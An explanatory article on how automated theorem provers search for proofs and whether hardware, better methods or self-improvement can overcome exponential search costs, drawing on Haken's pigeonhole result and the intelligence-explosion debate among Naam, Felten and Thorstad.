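# Diminishing returns in automated theorem proving, and whether provers can accelerate their own progress

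## How theorem provers work and what counts as diminishing returns

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that studies programs that find proofs. A user gives the program, called a theorem prover, a statement and a list of assumptions, and it searches for logical steps that lead from the assumptions to the statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces an early working example to 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on their Logic Theory Machine. Mathematicians have since used provers to settle open questions, and engineers use them to look for faults in chips and software.

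A theorem prover is a narrow system, meaning one built for a single kind of task. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Researchers disagree about how much provers can gain from faster computers given this growth, and about whether a good prover could help produce a better one. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a proof search works and how people measure improvement in provers.

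### Formal proofs and the search for them

A formal proof is a list of statements in which every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The rules refer only to the form of the statements, so a machine can check each line without understanding the subject. A set of such rules is called a proof system. Logicians want a proof system to be sound, meaning that true assumptions never lead to a false conclusion, and ideally also complete, meaning that every statement that follows from the assumptions has a proof.

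In first-order logic, the standard language for statements about "all" and "some", a complete prover with a fair search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. An hour into a run, a user often cannot tell whether a statement is hard to prove or has no proof. In practice, many runs end because time or memory runs out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) works through a search small enough to follow by hand. With everyday words replacing its letters, the assumptions are that every traveller came by bus or train, that everyone who came by bus has a ticket, and that everyone who came by train has a ticket. The statement to prove is that somebody has a ticket. Like most provers, the program assumes the opposite, that nobody has a ticket, and looks for a contradiction. Under this assumption, an arbitrary traveller,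 Ann, has no ticket.

A theorem prover can work with only one inference rule, resolution, which John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. From "p or q" and "not q, or r", the prover infers "p or r".

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x came by bus, or x came by train | assumption |
| 2 | x did not come by bus, or x has a ticket | assumption |
| 3 | x did not come by train, or x has a ticket | assumption |
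| 4 | Ann has no ticket | opposite of the conclusion |
| 5 | Ann did not come by bus | lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Ann came by train | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | Ann has a ticket | lines 3 and 6 |
| 8 | contradiction | lines 4 and 7 |

This run is short because the program follows a strategy of always combining the newest line with an older one. Without a strategy, it would combine every pair of lines, add all the results to the list, and start again. On the same problem, the encyclopedia's brute-force run takes 21 lines and derives "Ann has a ticket" six times before it reaches the contradiction.

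Of the 21 lines, seventeen are derived, and only three of those contribute to that contradiction, whereas the strategic run used four. Brute force therefore found a slightly shorter proof, but took about four times as much work. Proof length and search effort are separate quantities, and a strategy can improve one at the expense of the other. The wasted work is harmless at this scale, but according to the same article, research problems call for derivations of thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps.

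### Classical provers, SAT solvers and language-model provers

Classical provers such as E and Vampire search for proofs using logical rules and rules of thumb that people wrote by hand. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) describes their usual procedure, which keeps a passive collection of statements not yet processed and an active collection of those already processed. In each round, the program moves one statement from passive to active, combines it with the other active statements, and puts the results in the passive collection. Much depends on which statement the program moves next. To choose it, provers typically keep several queues, each ranking the passive statements by a different formula, and draw from them in a fixed ratio.

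*When Agda met Vampire* (Šinkarovs and Rawson, 2026) describes the theorem prover Vampire as a push-button system, which runs without guidance until it has an answer or reaches a limit set by the user. Šinkarovs and Rawson connected it to Agda, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, and it automatically derived properties of a number system that had taken professional Agda developers two full days to derive. *The Vampire Diary* (2025), a paper by Vampire's developers, reports that it proved more problems than any rival in every division of a recent world championship for theorem provers.

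Vampire's proofs need outside checking because it has around 200 inference rules and no small trusted core to check them. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) describes how Vampire can write out its proofs for a second program to verify step by step.

SAT solvers work on a simpler language, made up of formulas whose variables can only be true or false. A solver decides whether any combination of values makes a formula true. To prove a statement, a user encodes its negation and uses the solver to show that no combination makes it true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a program could in principle try them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that a machine that needs a thousandth of a second to do this for 10 variables would need 13 days for 40 variables and 365 centuries for 60.

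Actual solvers avoid checking most combinations. Suppose that four conditions must hold together: R; P or Q; not P, or Q; not P, or not Q. The solver sets R to true, as the first condition requires, and then tries setting P to true. The third condition now requires Q to be true, but the fourth requires it to be false. This conflict rules out every combination in which P is true. The solver backs up, sets P to false, and finds that Q must be true, which satisfies all four conditions. Modern solvers also record the cause of each conflict to avoid repeating it, a technique called conflict-driven learning, and they handle practical problems with thousands of variables. The figure of 365 centuries therefore applies to exhaustive search and is a poor estimate of how long a solver would take on any particular formula.

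In a language-model prover, a language model writes the proof and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. The checker is often Lean, a proof assistant that combines a language for stating mathematics with a program that verifies every step. Lean users seldom write out the lowest-level steps. They give commands, called tactics, that transform the current proof state, which is the list of what they know and what they still have to show. Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, then checks the complete argument the tactics produce.

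*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses this arrangement. A neural network reads the proof state, suggests promising tactics, and estimates how difficult the rest of the proof is. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, obtains new proof states, and spends most of its effort on the branches estimated to be easiest to finish. Other systems write an entire proof before submitting it. With either method, the model can guess freely because a wrong guess only wastes time.

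As Jiang and colleagues stress, the kernel's acceptance of a proof shows only that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind, and whether the result is new.

The families also overlap. Vampire now uses SAT solving, and some researchers train neural networks to pick the next statement in a classical prover. All three kinds of program must still choose among many possible steps, so the same arithmetic applies, at least roughly, to each.

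### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a prover has b possible next steps at every point, a number called the branching factor. There are then bⁿ candidate proofs of n steps. If b is 5, there are 3,125 candidate proofs of five steps, which is a trivial number to search. There are about 8.9 × 10³⁴ candidates of fifty steps, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ years to test them all.

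Now turn the question round and fix the budget. A prover that can afford B candidates reaches the length n at which bⁿ = B, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln B / ln b.

(Shorter candidates also use up some of the budget. With b = 5 they add about a quarter to the total, too little to change anything here.)

If the budget doubles, n rises by ln 2 / ln b, which is 0.43 steps for b = 5. A thousandfold increase adds 4.3 steps, and one full step requires five times the hardware. The gain from a doubling doesn't depend on B, so it is the same whether the prover could already manage five steps or fifty. But each doubling requires adding as much hardware as the prover already has. Each further unit of hardware therefore adds less to n than the previous one, which is the ordinary meaning of diminishing returns.

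Chess programs face the same problem when they look ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn, where looking four turns ahead requires 10,000 evaluations and looking six turns ahead requires a million.

The formula is a simplification that understates the difficulty of the search in some ways and overstates it in others. It treats b as fixed, but a prover that works in Lean has no limit on the number of possible next steps, because a step may introduce any mathematical expression. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) lists this "infinite action space" among the main obstacles to learning in formal mathematics. OpenAI addressed it by having a language model propose a manageable number of steps. In a classical prover, b grows during the run as derived statements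 accumulate. The search can also be easier than the formula suggests, because a theorem usually has many proofs, any of which will do, and a program that spots duplicates need not explore them twice.

The value of b depends on the method. With b = 5, a budget of 10¹² candidates reaches 17.2 steps. If a better rule for choosing steps leaves only three worth trying at each point, the same budget reaches 25.2 steps. To get that far with b = 5, the prover would need about 380,000 times the hardware. A new proof system can also help by making the proof itself shorter, which lowers n. Growth is still exponential with the new method, but a curve that plots one program's performance against its hardware is little help in predicting the next program's performance.

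### Three questions about progress

The discussion so far has mixed two questions, and there is a third. All three are easy to confuse because they concern whether progress will continue.

*Returns to compute* are how much more a fixed program can solve when its compute budget B rises. The 0.43 of a step is one such return, calculated under simple assumptions.

Researchers improve provers by finding better strategies, proof systems that allow shorter proofs, and better ways to train networks. The returns to this research may also diminish if the easy improvements come first, but the formula for n gives no reason to expect them to diminish at the same rate. Economists summarise returns to research with r, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

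A system is in a feedback loop if its output helps to produce its successor. OpenAI's 2022 prover had a simple loop, in which OpenAI added each new proof the prover found to the data for the next round of training. Such a loop does not imply ever faster progress. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor, after which returns diminish. It gives the example of smartphone sales, which grew explosively until the market was full.

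The strength of a self-improvement loop also depends on the work that the prover doesn't do. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models the effect of AI on research fields and finds that it depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks elsewhere (Jones, 2025). Building a prover also involves writing code, running experiments and collecting problems, and a prover that became a thousand times faster at finding proofs might not speed up most of that work.

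Talk of progress "speeding up" needs a definition as well. The usual test is the growth rate, the percentage gain per year:

- Progress is *decelerating* if the growth rate falls. A prover that solves 100 problems in one year, 110 in the next and 120 in the third gains ten each time, but its growth rate has gone from 10 per cent to 9.1.
- It is *steady* if the growth rate holds, as in 100, 110, 121.
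- It is *self-accelerating* if the growth rate rises because of a feedback loop, with no rise in outside inputs. The series 100, 110, 124 would qualify if the prover's own output had caused the extra gain. It would not qualify if the laboratory had simply hired more people.

By this test, a program that improves by the same amount every year counts as decelerating. That may seem harsh, and it is one reason two people can disagree about the same record.

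### How the verdict depends on the measure of output

The other reason is that they may be measuring different things. For example, a prover might keep the same method and a branching factor of 5 while its hardware doubles thirty times, and it might be tested on two sets of 100 theorems each. In set A, 60 theorems have proofs of eight steps or fewer and the other 40 need at least thirty steps. In set B, 10 theorems have proofs of eight steps or fewer and the other 90 need fifteen. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula above.

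| Doublings of hardware | Candidates per run | Proof length within reach | Set A solved | Set B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁶ | 8.6 steps | 60% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.02 × 10⁹ | 12.9 steps | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.05 × 10¹² | 17.2 steps | 60% | 100% |
| 30 | 1.07 × 10¹⁵ | 21.5 steps | 60% | 100% |

This prover's speed grows exponentially, at a constant rate. The length of the proofs it can find grows only linearly, by 4.3 steps in every row, so the growth rate for length drops from 50 per cent to 33 and then to 25. Someone who saw only the results on test set A would conclude that thirty doublings had achieved nothing. Someone who saw only test set B would report a long stagnation, a sudden breakthrough and then stagnation again, although the prover improved steadily throughout. Because the share of problems solved cannot exceed 100 per cent, results on any fixed test set eventually plateau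 if the prover keeps improving.

Real records show the same ambiguity. Thompson and colleagues found that in computer chess a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. They present this as a case of exponential input for linear output, but the Elo scale is logarithmic. Under its standard formula, a 242-point lead means odds of about four to one in favor of the stronger player, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by about four. Measured in odds instead of rating points, the returns follow a power law and diminish much more gently. Diminishing returns also need not stop progress over time. In the same data, computing power grew by a factor of about 10⁸ between 1957 and 2019, fast enough for ratings to climb by some 38 points a year.

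Extra search time brought AlphaProof modest gains. When Hubert and colleagues raised it from 2 minutes to 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips, a 360-fold increase, the share of problems solved rose by just over ten percentage points on two sets of competition problems. They also compared versions of the system from different stages of training. The final version solved about 30 per cent of olympiad problems with only 300 steps of simulated search, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more. Training therefore greatly reduced the search needed for a given solve rate, though it used a great deal of computation itself.

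Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on whether resources are plotted in equal increments or in doublings. According to slides from TPTP, the project behind a widely used library of test problems for provers, every system has a "Peter Principle Point", past which a linear increase in resources has little effect. The formula predicts a similar pattern. For b = 5, going from one hour to two adds 0.43 of a step, but going from nine hours to ten adds only 0.07. The curve flattens quickly when plotted against hours, even though it is a straight line when plotted against doublings. The slides are right that, in practice, an extra hour late in a run is seldom worth much, but a flat stretch on a graph against hours does not show that a prover has reached a limit.

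Comparisons with other fields can also mislead. In *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–1999*, Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner (2000) called progress in their field slow relative to some aspects of commercial information technology, and attributed this to the extreme difficulty of the problem. That was a very high standard in the late 1990s, when processor speeds were growing exponentially. Anyone claiming that provers show diminishing returns therefore has to specify the output, the input and the scale on which they are plotted.

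### Three views

There are three broad views about what this implies for the future of provers. Dean and Naibo (2024), two philosophers of mathematics, argue that exponential search limits the gains, because theorems about computation show that finding proofs is inherently hard, and today's provers, SAT solvers and language models are still forms of brute-force search. Others hold that better methods keep raising the limit, because each new strategy or proof system changes which theorems can be proved within a given budget. The most far-reaching view is that a prover could speed up its own improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes an analogous argument about AI systems able to do AI research, which might accelerate progress if the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

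## The view that exponential search caps the gains from hardware

The case for a cap begins with theorems about proofs and ends with a forecast about machines. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Some theorems have only extremely long proofs, and the work of finding a proof grows exponentially with its length.
2. Each doubling of hardware therefore adds only a little to what a given prover can do.
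3. Designing a better prover is a hard problem of the same kind, so each improvement costs more than the last.
4. A prover that helped to design its successors would therefore add less with every generation.

Logicians have proved that very long proofs exist, and the small return on each doubling of hardware follows from the exponential growth of search. The claims about design come from a wider debate about AI, in which theorem proving is one example of a hard task.

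### Short theorems with very long proofs

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. This is why a prover may run forever without reaching an answer. It also means that no computable function of a theorem's length can bound the length of its shortest proof.

There is no computable formula f such that every theorem of L symbols has a proof of at most f(L) symbols. If there were, a program could take any statement, compute f(L), write out every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them was a valid proof. The statement would be a theorem only if the program found one. The program would therefore always finish with the right answer, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

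However generous the formula, some theorems have shortest proofs longer than it allows. This is true whether f(L) is 10ᴸ or 10 raised to the power 10ᴸ. No increase in hardware will bring all of these theorems within reach. But the argument doesn't show which theorems they are or how often a mathematician would meet one. It also applies equally to people and machines, so it can't show that provers will stall at any particular level of skill.

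### Haken's theorem about pigeons

Formulas made of true/false variables are decidable, since a program can try every combination of values, but their proofs can still be very long. Armin Haken proved this in 1985 for resolution, the inference rule in the bus-and-train example. His example was the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

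Suppose three pigeons, A, B and C, each need their own hole, but there are only two holes. A SAT solver needs six variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and nine conditions, three that give every pigeon a hole and six that stop any two pigeons from sharing one. No arrangement meets all nine. If A takes the first hole, B must take the second, and C has nowhere to go. If A takes the second, B must take the first, and C again has nowhere to go.

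With n holes and n + 1 pigeons, there are n! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × n) ways for the first n pigeons to fill the holes, and a prover that checks them one by one soon runs out of time. It can do much better by tracking only which holes are full, because there are just 2ⁿ possible sets of full holes and it doesn't matter which pigeon is in which hole.

| Holes | Variables | Conditions | Ways to fill the holes | Sets of full holes |
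|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 81 | 120 | 32 |
| 10 | 110 | 561 | 3.6 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 420 | 4,221 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.05 million |
| 50 | 2,550 | 63,801 | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The shortcut saves an enormous amount of work, but the remaining work is still exponential. Haken showed that no shortcut within resolution can avoid this, because once n is large enough, every resolution proof of the principle has at least cⁿ steps, where c is a fixed number greater than 1. If c were 2, each doubling of the hardware would let a prover handle about one more pigeon in the same time.

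Haken's bound is stronger than the count of bⁿ candidate proofs in the arithmetic of search, because it applies to the length of the proof itself. A good prover could skip most of those candidates, but even one that chose the correct step every time would have to write out exponentially many lines. The bound also covers standard conflict-driven SAT solvers. Every conflict such a solver records follows from earlier conditions by resolution, so a complete run on the pigeonhole formula contains a resolution proof and can't be much shorter than one.

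However, Haken's theorem is about one family of formulas and one proof system. A child who can count can see that three pigeons won't fit into two holes, one to a hole. Resolution has no compact way to express a count, and proof systems that can express counts compactly have short proofs of this pigeonhole principle.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with short proofs of every valid formula of true/false variables exists if and only if NP and coNP, two classes in the theory of computation, are equal. Whether they are equal is an open question, but most specialists expect that they differ. If so, every proof system has hard formulas like the pigeonhole formulas, and a defender of the cap can argue that better rules only change which formulas are hard. Even then, the hard formulas might be ones that nobody needs to prove.

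### From hard problems to slow progress

Defenders of a cap want to refute an idea about how fast machines improve, which goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The science fiction author Ramez Naam replies in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that interesting problems become much harder as they grow. His main example is computational chemistry. He points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult. The exact equations are intractable for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system. He then supposes, by analogy, that designing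 a machine of intelligence N also takes time proportional to N².

The original version of Naam's post, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, contained an error. Naam claimed that a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He got this figure by dividing the square root of 2, about 1.41, by 2. But on that scale a team of intelligence 1 could only have built a machine of intelligence 1, and Naam had assumed that it built one of intelligence 2. Because the machine can do twice the work of the team, it can produce a design √2 times as good as the team's, which gives the successor an intelligence of about 2.83. Naam has since corrected the post.

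With the correction, a machine of intelligence I builds a successor of intelligence 2√I. Starting from 2, the sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and approaches 4, double the starting value, without reaching it. The first successor is about 40 per cent better than its designer, and the second is 19 per cent better than the first. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows linearly, or very nearly so, with its level.

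How near is very near? The exponent of 2 came from chemistry, and other exponents give quite different ceilings:

| Cost of designing intelligence N | First successor | Ceiling (team = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | none |
| N¹·¹ | 3.76 | 2,048 |
| N¹·⁵ | 3.17 | 8 |
| N² | 2.83 | 4 |
| N³ | 2.52 | 2.83 |

At an exponent of 1.1, growth eventually stops, but only at two thousand times the intelligence of the original team, a limit few people would find reassuring.

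The ceiling also depends on giving every generation the same amount of working time and making it start from scratch. If each machine instead continues from where its predecessor stopped, the ceiling disappears. Under the N² rule, a machine twice as intelligent does twice as much work in a year, but the next unit of intelligence also takes twice as much work. Intelligence therefore rises by a constant amount each year for as long as the work continues. In the economists' terms, r is one half, because doubling the cumulative effort multiplies intelligence by √2, which is half a doubling. The percentage growth rate still falls, so Naam's assumption does rule out self-acceleration, but it allows intelligence to rise very far.

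Naam also cites the history of Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and, he guesses, millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then help design the next ones. This feedback loop helped drive decades of rapid growth in computing power, but each doubling still took roughly the same time.

In 2026 Naam restated his case using measurements of current AI systems. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI and that he could be the next to do so. A sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, considers using extra hardware to run more copies of a system. It argues that many agents working in parallel get through a list of problems faster, but that their gains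 on harder problems shrink very quickly. Naam says the experimental data behind this is thinner than he would like.

### Felten's argument from chess

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, made the argument in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He used evidence from computer chess, where progress has been measured for decades. His graph shows the Elo ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period, the speed of computers grew exponentially, and so, by Felten's account, did the performance of the algorithms. Because the record reflects research as well as hardware, it is more useful for forecasting than a test of one program on faster machines.

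Felten then asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produced only linear growth in its skill as a designer. Write I for intelligence. Skill at design then grows with the logarithm of I, and since that skill sets the pace of improvement,

dI/dT = k ln I,

where T is time and k is a constant. For large T, the solution grows like T ln T. To see why, suppose that k is 1 and that I equals T ln T. The slope of that curve is ln T + 1. The equation requires a slope of ln I, which is ln T + ln ln T. The ratio between the two approaches 1 as T grows, because ln T dwarfs the other terms.

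With k equal to 1 and time in years, the numbers look like this:

| Intelligence | Gain per year | Growth rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 23% | 3.7 years |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69% | 137 years |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0014% | about 70,000 years |

A machine with 100,000 times the intelligence improves only six times as fast in absolute terms. It does get better at improving itself, but by so little that its growth is hard to distinguish from linear.

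Several readers objected that Felten had got a straight line by choosing a logarithmic scale. He answered them in the third post of the series, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He agreed that exponentiating the ratings gives an alternative scale, which he called ExpElo. It makes exactly the same predictions about who will win, but shows the same progress as exponential. Rescaling can turn any linear record into an exponential one, or the reverse, so he asked which scale best captures what people mean by skill at the task. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the present debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

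That is a fair reason for using Elo to compare players, but it has little bearing on the forecast. A feedback loop depends on how much faster a better machine improves its successor, and a chess rating on either scale doesn't measure that. The choice of scale also changes the forecast a great deal. By the figures of Thompson and colleagues, ten times the computing power multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four, so the odds grow roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. If skill at design behaved like the odds, dI/dT would be proportional to I⁰·⁶, and intelligence would grow roughly as T²·⁵. After a tenfold increase in time, it would be more than 300 times higher, compared with somewhat more than ten times under T ln T. Neither curve is self-accelerating, since the growth rate falls in both, so Felten's conclusion on this point holds on either scale.

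A reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that only the order in which programs rank is real, so any number attached to their skill is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but replied that other tasks have natural measures, such as the share of images that a recognition program gets wrong.

In the same post, Felten also argued that chess ratings would soon level off on either scale because nobody can play better than perfectly. He cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600 points, when the best programs stood at 3400 to 3500 and were gaining about 50 points a year. Provers face no such ceiling. No computable formula limits the length of proofs, so there will always be harder theorems for a better prover to find.

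### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Felten thinks that people who predict an explosion should have to explain why design would escape the diminishing returns found in chess. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this into a full critique in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He claims that defenders of explosive growth have assumed extraordinary rates of growth without supporting them, not that such growth is impossible. For example, in a model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

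One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. By an estimate he cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only vast increases in labour and capital kept computing power doubling on schedule. This makes Naam's Intel example look like stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion, because even with a feedback loop the industry needed far more outside input to keep its pace. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

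Thorstad's evidence that performance lags behind computing power is less independent than it looks, because it comes largely from the study by Thompson and colleagues, which includes the chess record and raises the same question of scale. He invites his opponents to supply plausible measures that show consistent exponential growth. The odds of winning at chess are one candidate, though he could reasonably ask why they should count as a measure of intelligence.

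Thorstad argues most effectively against the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing's abilities differed only modestly from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment early in the field's history, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have done what he did.

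Felten wrote in his opening post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human output had done so over the long run, and that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Thorstad uses population to make the opposite point. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated its growth to infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at about 11 billion. Both are right about the record. A feedback loop can accelerate across several orders of magnitude, but nobody can tell from the acceleration alone when it will end.

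How far self-improvement can eventually go matters less for provers than it does in a debate about machines far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad accepts that diminishing productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A prover that made its successor ten times better and then stalled would still be a remarkable tool for mathematicians, even if it would disappoint Good.

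### The difficulty of designing a prover

The weakest premise in the argument is that we can infer how hard it is to design better provers from how hard it is to prove theorems. Church, Turing and Haken all considered a machine that must handle the particular statement it is given. The designer of a prover has far more freedom, because any change that helps with the theorems people want to prove is useful, even if it doesn't help with pigeonhole formulas.

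The premise would hold for a system that changed its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such a system would face the full difficulty of proof search each time. Developers usually try a change on a set of test problems and keep it if the prover solves more of them. This takes a good idea and some computing time, and the theorems about proof length do not establish how much of either is needed.

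Naam's exponent has the same weakness. In chemistry, N² describes how the computation a simulation needs grows with the size of the molecule, and nothing connects the size of a molecule to units of intelligence. Felten acknowledges the gap in his own version, writing that we can't know for sure whether designing machines is like chess, though his background in complexity theory leads him to find it very plausible. Gwern replies that such results describe worst cases and leave out the constant factors that often decide what a machine can do in practice.

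The premise could also fail in the other direction, if designing provers is harder than proving theorems. A checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof at once, but it may take weeks of experiments to find out whether a new way of training a prover works. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, since a program can be very good at proving theorems without being able to design anything.

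Even if AI research closely resembles theorem proving, that wouldn't show that the gains from hardware are capped. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics at which current systems excel. He therefore expects fast progress in AI research, since systems that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 went on to solve famous open problems within a few years.

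## The view that better methods keep moving the limit

Haken's theorem on the pigeonhole principle and the formula n = ln B / ln b both describe a prover whose method never changes. But researchers do change methods, and a good enough new one can help more than any plausible gain in hardware.

### The effective branching factor

Provers skip most of the steps that the rules allow. A prover's *effective branching factor* is the number of branches per node that a regular tree as deep as the proof would need to contain as many steps as the prover tried. In the bus-and-train example, brute force derived seventeen lines to find a three-step proof. Since 2.17 + 2.17² + 2.17³ is about 17, its effective branching factor was 2.17. The run with a strategy derived four lines and needed all four, so its factor was exactly 1.

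With a budget of 10¹² candidates, the formula gives these results:

| Effective branching factor | Proof length within reach | Extra steps per doubling of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 39.9 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 68.1 | 1.71 |
| 1.1 | 290 | 7.27 |

Cutting the factor from 5 to 2 multiplies the proof length within reach by ln 5 / ln 2, or about 2.3, at any budget. Getting from 17.2 steps to 39.9 with the old method would require about 7 × 10¹⁵ times the hardware. That is 53 doublings, or more than a century at one doubling every two years. Each further doubling also adds more than twice as many steps with the better method as with the old one, so better methods make new hardware more valuable.

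Learned guidance lowers the effective branching factor by making good guesses more likely. Suppose a language model writes a proof one step at a time and picks a useful step with probability p. An attempt at an n-step proof succeeds with probability pⁿ, so the prover needs about 1/pⁿ attempts, and its effective branching factor is 1/p. For a proof of 40 steps, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time needs about 9 × 10²⁷ attempts. At 50 per cent it needs about 10¹², and at 90 per cent it needs 68. In real proofs, p varies from step to step. If one step needs an idea that the model proposes once in a billion tries, the proof will take at least a billion attempts on average, however good the model is at the other 39.

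A lemma shortens a proof by replacing many steps with one. If a prover's library of lemmas cuts a proof from 40 steps to 20, the number of candidates at b = 5 falls from 5⁴⁰ to 5²⁰. Measured against the original 40 steps, that is an effective branching factor of √5, or about 2.24. The library also adds options at every step, but in this example the search is still smaller as long as there are fewer than 25 options per step.

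Reusing lemmas can save even more. If each proof in a chain of 30 lemmas uses the previous lemma twice, a prover that stores its lemmas has to find 30 short proofs, while one that rederives a lemma at every use must derive the first one about half a billion times. SAT solvers that simply backtrack cannot reuse lemmas. Their runs correspond to tree-like resolution, a restricted form of resolution in which each derived line can be used only once. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) contains the first mathematical proof that conflict-driven learning, considered as a proof system, is exponentially stronger than tree-like resolution. This explains a speed-up that engineers had already seen in practice, although a solver must branch on its variables in the right order to get the full benefit.

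A prover can also divide a theorem into subgoals. Four subgoals of ten steps each take 4 × 5¹⁰ candidates, about 39 million, compared with 9 × 10²⁷ for a single search of 40 steps. The prover first has to guess the three statements that separate the four parts. At 39 million candidates per guess, it could make about 10²⁰ wrong guesses before it had tried as many candidates as the single search. But there are infinitely many statements to guess from, and a failed search for a subgoal often doesn't show whether the subgoal is false or only hard to prove.

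### Shorter proofs in stronger systems

Haken's bound on the pigeonhole principle holds for resolution. In 1966 Grigori Tseitin presented *extended resolution*, which adds a rule that lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula made from earlier variables. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains that a checker must make sure each definition follows this rule. The abbreviation adds no assumptions about the earlier variables, so it can't make a false conclusion provable.

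Stephen Cook used such abbreviations in 1976 to prove the pigeonhole principle in a number of steps that grows only as n⁴. With pigeons A, B and C and two holes, for example, his method removes C and the second hole. If A or B was in that hole, that pigeon moves to the place C has left. The new variable A′ stands for "A is in the first hole, or A is in the second and C is in the first", and B′ is defined the same way for B.

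Resolution can now derive A′. If A isn't in the first hole, it is in the second, which forces C into the first. B′ is true for the same reason. But A′ and B′ can't both be true, because in every case two of the original pigeons would share a hole. With n holes, each round of abbreviations removes one pigeon and one hole, until only one hole is left for two pigeons.

*Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) counts 26,169,100 clauses in Cook's proof for 100 holes and constructs another with 2,456,527. When proof length grows as n⁴, doubling the hardware makes it possible to handle 19 per cent more pigeons, however many it could handle before, rather than only a fixed number more, as under exponential growth. But when Grosof and colleagues ran two leading SAT solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, on the same formulas, the length of the solvers' proofs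 still grew exponentially. Beyond ten holes, these proofs were far longer than either of the manual ones.

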